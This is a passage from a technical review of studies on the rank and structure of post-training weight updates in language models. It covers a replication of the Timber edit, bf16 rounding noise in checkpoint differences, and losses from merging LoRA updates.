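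| Base plus real update (the post-trained model) | 64.5 | 0.13 |

An update can therefore badly damage a model or turn it into a working assistant while barely changing the eRank. Many of the damaged models' answers ran past the length limit, but even among finished answers, only 7 to 8 percent were right, compared with 63 percent for the base model.

The update with the real singular values and random directions has the same rank as the real update by every measure in this section, yet it destroys the model's ability to solve the problems. The real update's usefulness must therefore depend on its directions, which no measure of rank describes. The experiment shows only that an unchanged eRank can't settle whether post-training is deep, and the result comes from one small model and one test.

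### Testing the Timber edit

Wu and colleagues also used eRank to edit post-trained models. Their method, Timber, keeps the strongest directions of an update, up to its eRank, and multiplies the singular values of the rest by a factor λ below 1. They argue that moving the weights slightly back towards the base model makes the answers more varied without reducing their accuracy.

They report a higher average score in all seven models they edited, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. They tried three values of λ and say they chose among them using a separate mathematics competition. But in every model, the value they report is also the best of the three on the benchmarks in their main results, so some of the gain may come from how they selected λ. With λ fixed at the recommended 0.2, all seven averages still rise, but three rise by less than 0.3 points.

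In the main results, Qwen3-0.6B gained most on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Its score rose from 23.7 to 28.8 percent with λ = 0.8, a surprisingly large gain for such a small edit. In this model the cutoff leaves only 1.1 percent of the update's energy in the tail, so shrinking the tail by a fifth changes the update by about 2 percent of its norm. The unedited score is also no better than guessing, which makes a lucky result more likely.

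Altaf found no such gain. The unedited model scored 25.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, and Timber's edit changed that score by less than one point at all three values of λ. The uncertainty was about ±3 points, so a small benefit remains possible. Altaf also set a lower limit on answer length than Wu and colleagues did and used different prompts, although doubling the limit made little difference.

Altaf also compared Timber with simpler edits on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, which allow more precise estimates. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is right, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight answers is right.

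| Edit to the update | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 85.1 |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 62.3 | 85.3 |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 63.1 | 85.9 |
| Same edit with a cutoff at the stable rank, λ = 0.5 | 62.9 | 86.9 |
| Whole update multiplied by about 0.75 | 65.8 | 87.8 |

Timber had no detectable effect, while shrinking the whole update raised both scores, so on this test choosing which directions to shrink brought no benefit over shrinking them all. But uniform scaling doesn't reliably help. It appeared to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by about 3 points, and Wu and colleagues found that multiplying the update of Llama-3.2-1B by 0.8 lowered its average score from 27.6 to 26.0. They also measured large gains in the variety of correct answers in Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Altaf didn't test that mode, so those gains remain unchecked.

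### Whether the measured update is the one training produced

All these comparisons assume that subtracting two checkpoints recovers the change made by training. But when updates are small, rounding to bf16 can hide real changes and add directions that training never produced. To estimate the added directions, Altaf simulated the rounding error for each released pair of checkpoints and used its largest singular value as a floor, because rounding alone can't produce a stronger direction. The table shows the results of this check for the post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B.

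| Stage | Size of update relative to weights (%) | Entries exactly zero (%) | Directions above the floor (%) | Threshold count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 9.8 | 0.0 | not computed | 0.939 | 0.080 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.4 | 38.8 | 13 | 0.908 | 0.012 |
| DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 51.6 | 3 | 0.922 | 0.013 |

The threshold count suggests that the DPO and reinforcement learning updates use more than 90 percent of the available directions, but rounding could account for most of these. Their low stable ranks suggest a few strong directions above the rounding noise. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from these updates, because so little of each is clearly distinguishable from rounding noise. The study also includes only one reinforcement learning update, so we still don't know whether such updates have a distinctive shape.

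The same check would be useful for the DPO step of OLMo-2-7B, which Ruscio and Thompson used to isolate preference training. Rounding noise spread evenly over all directions would pull the relative subspace fraction towards 1, so it wouldn't by itself explain the 2.67 they found for the query and key matrices.

A more basic mistake is to subtract the wrong base model. The weights of the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B have a cosine of 0.00 with those of the main base release, so the two models don't share a random initialisation. The SFT model's likely parent is a late pretraining checkpoint that the developers published separately, with which it has a cosine of 0.995. The difference between the unrelated models has a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real update, so the error can be detected from the cosine between the weights but not from the stable rank.

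Even with the right base model, the released weights may contain a different update from the one the optimiser learned. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained a small LoRA update for NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 to improve its work on long programming tasks. When they merged the update into the bf16 weights, only 34 percent of its norm remained, and the change in the served model had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with the trained update.

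Rounding changes the direction because it erases most entries and enlarges others. Suppose one entry of an update is 0.6 of a rounding step and 100 others are 0.2 of a step. Rounding changes the first entry to a full step and the others to zero. The served change keeps 48 percent of the update's norm but has a cosine of 0.29 with it. In the Nemotron update, only 2.6 percent of the entries were large enough not to round to zero. The served change contains about 9 percent of the trained update (0.34 × 0.26), and the rest of the change is at right angles to it.

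An analysis of the released weights would therefore mostly describe the effects of rounding. It would probably also find a high-rank update, even though LoRA had learned a low-rank one, because the surviving changes are scattered. In a version of the model with mostly 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 93 percent of the update's norm disappeared, and the 4-bit matrices didn't change at all.

The loss of direction also affected behaviour. Sandha and colleagues found that a standard LoRA update lost most of its benchmark gains after merging. They recovered the gains by rounding the merged weights at every training step and computing the loss with the rounded weights. This raised the bf16 model's score on a test of command-line tasks from 60.7 to 69.1. Rounding still removed about two-thirds of the update, but training could now adjust the part that remained.

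This case is extreme because the served weights changed by only about 0.003 percent of their norm. Most of the instruction-tuned models that Altaf examined changed by 6 to 13 percent, and rounding has little effect on updates of that size. For very small updates, one should analyse the served change to explain how the released model behaves, and the unmerged LoRA matrices to find out what the model learned in training.
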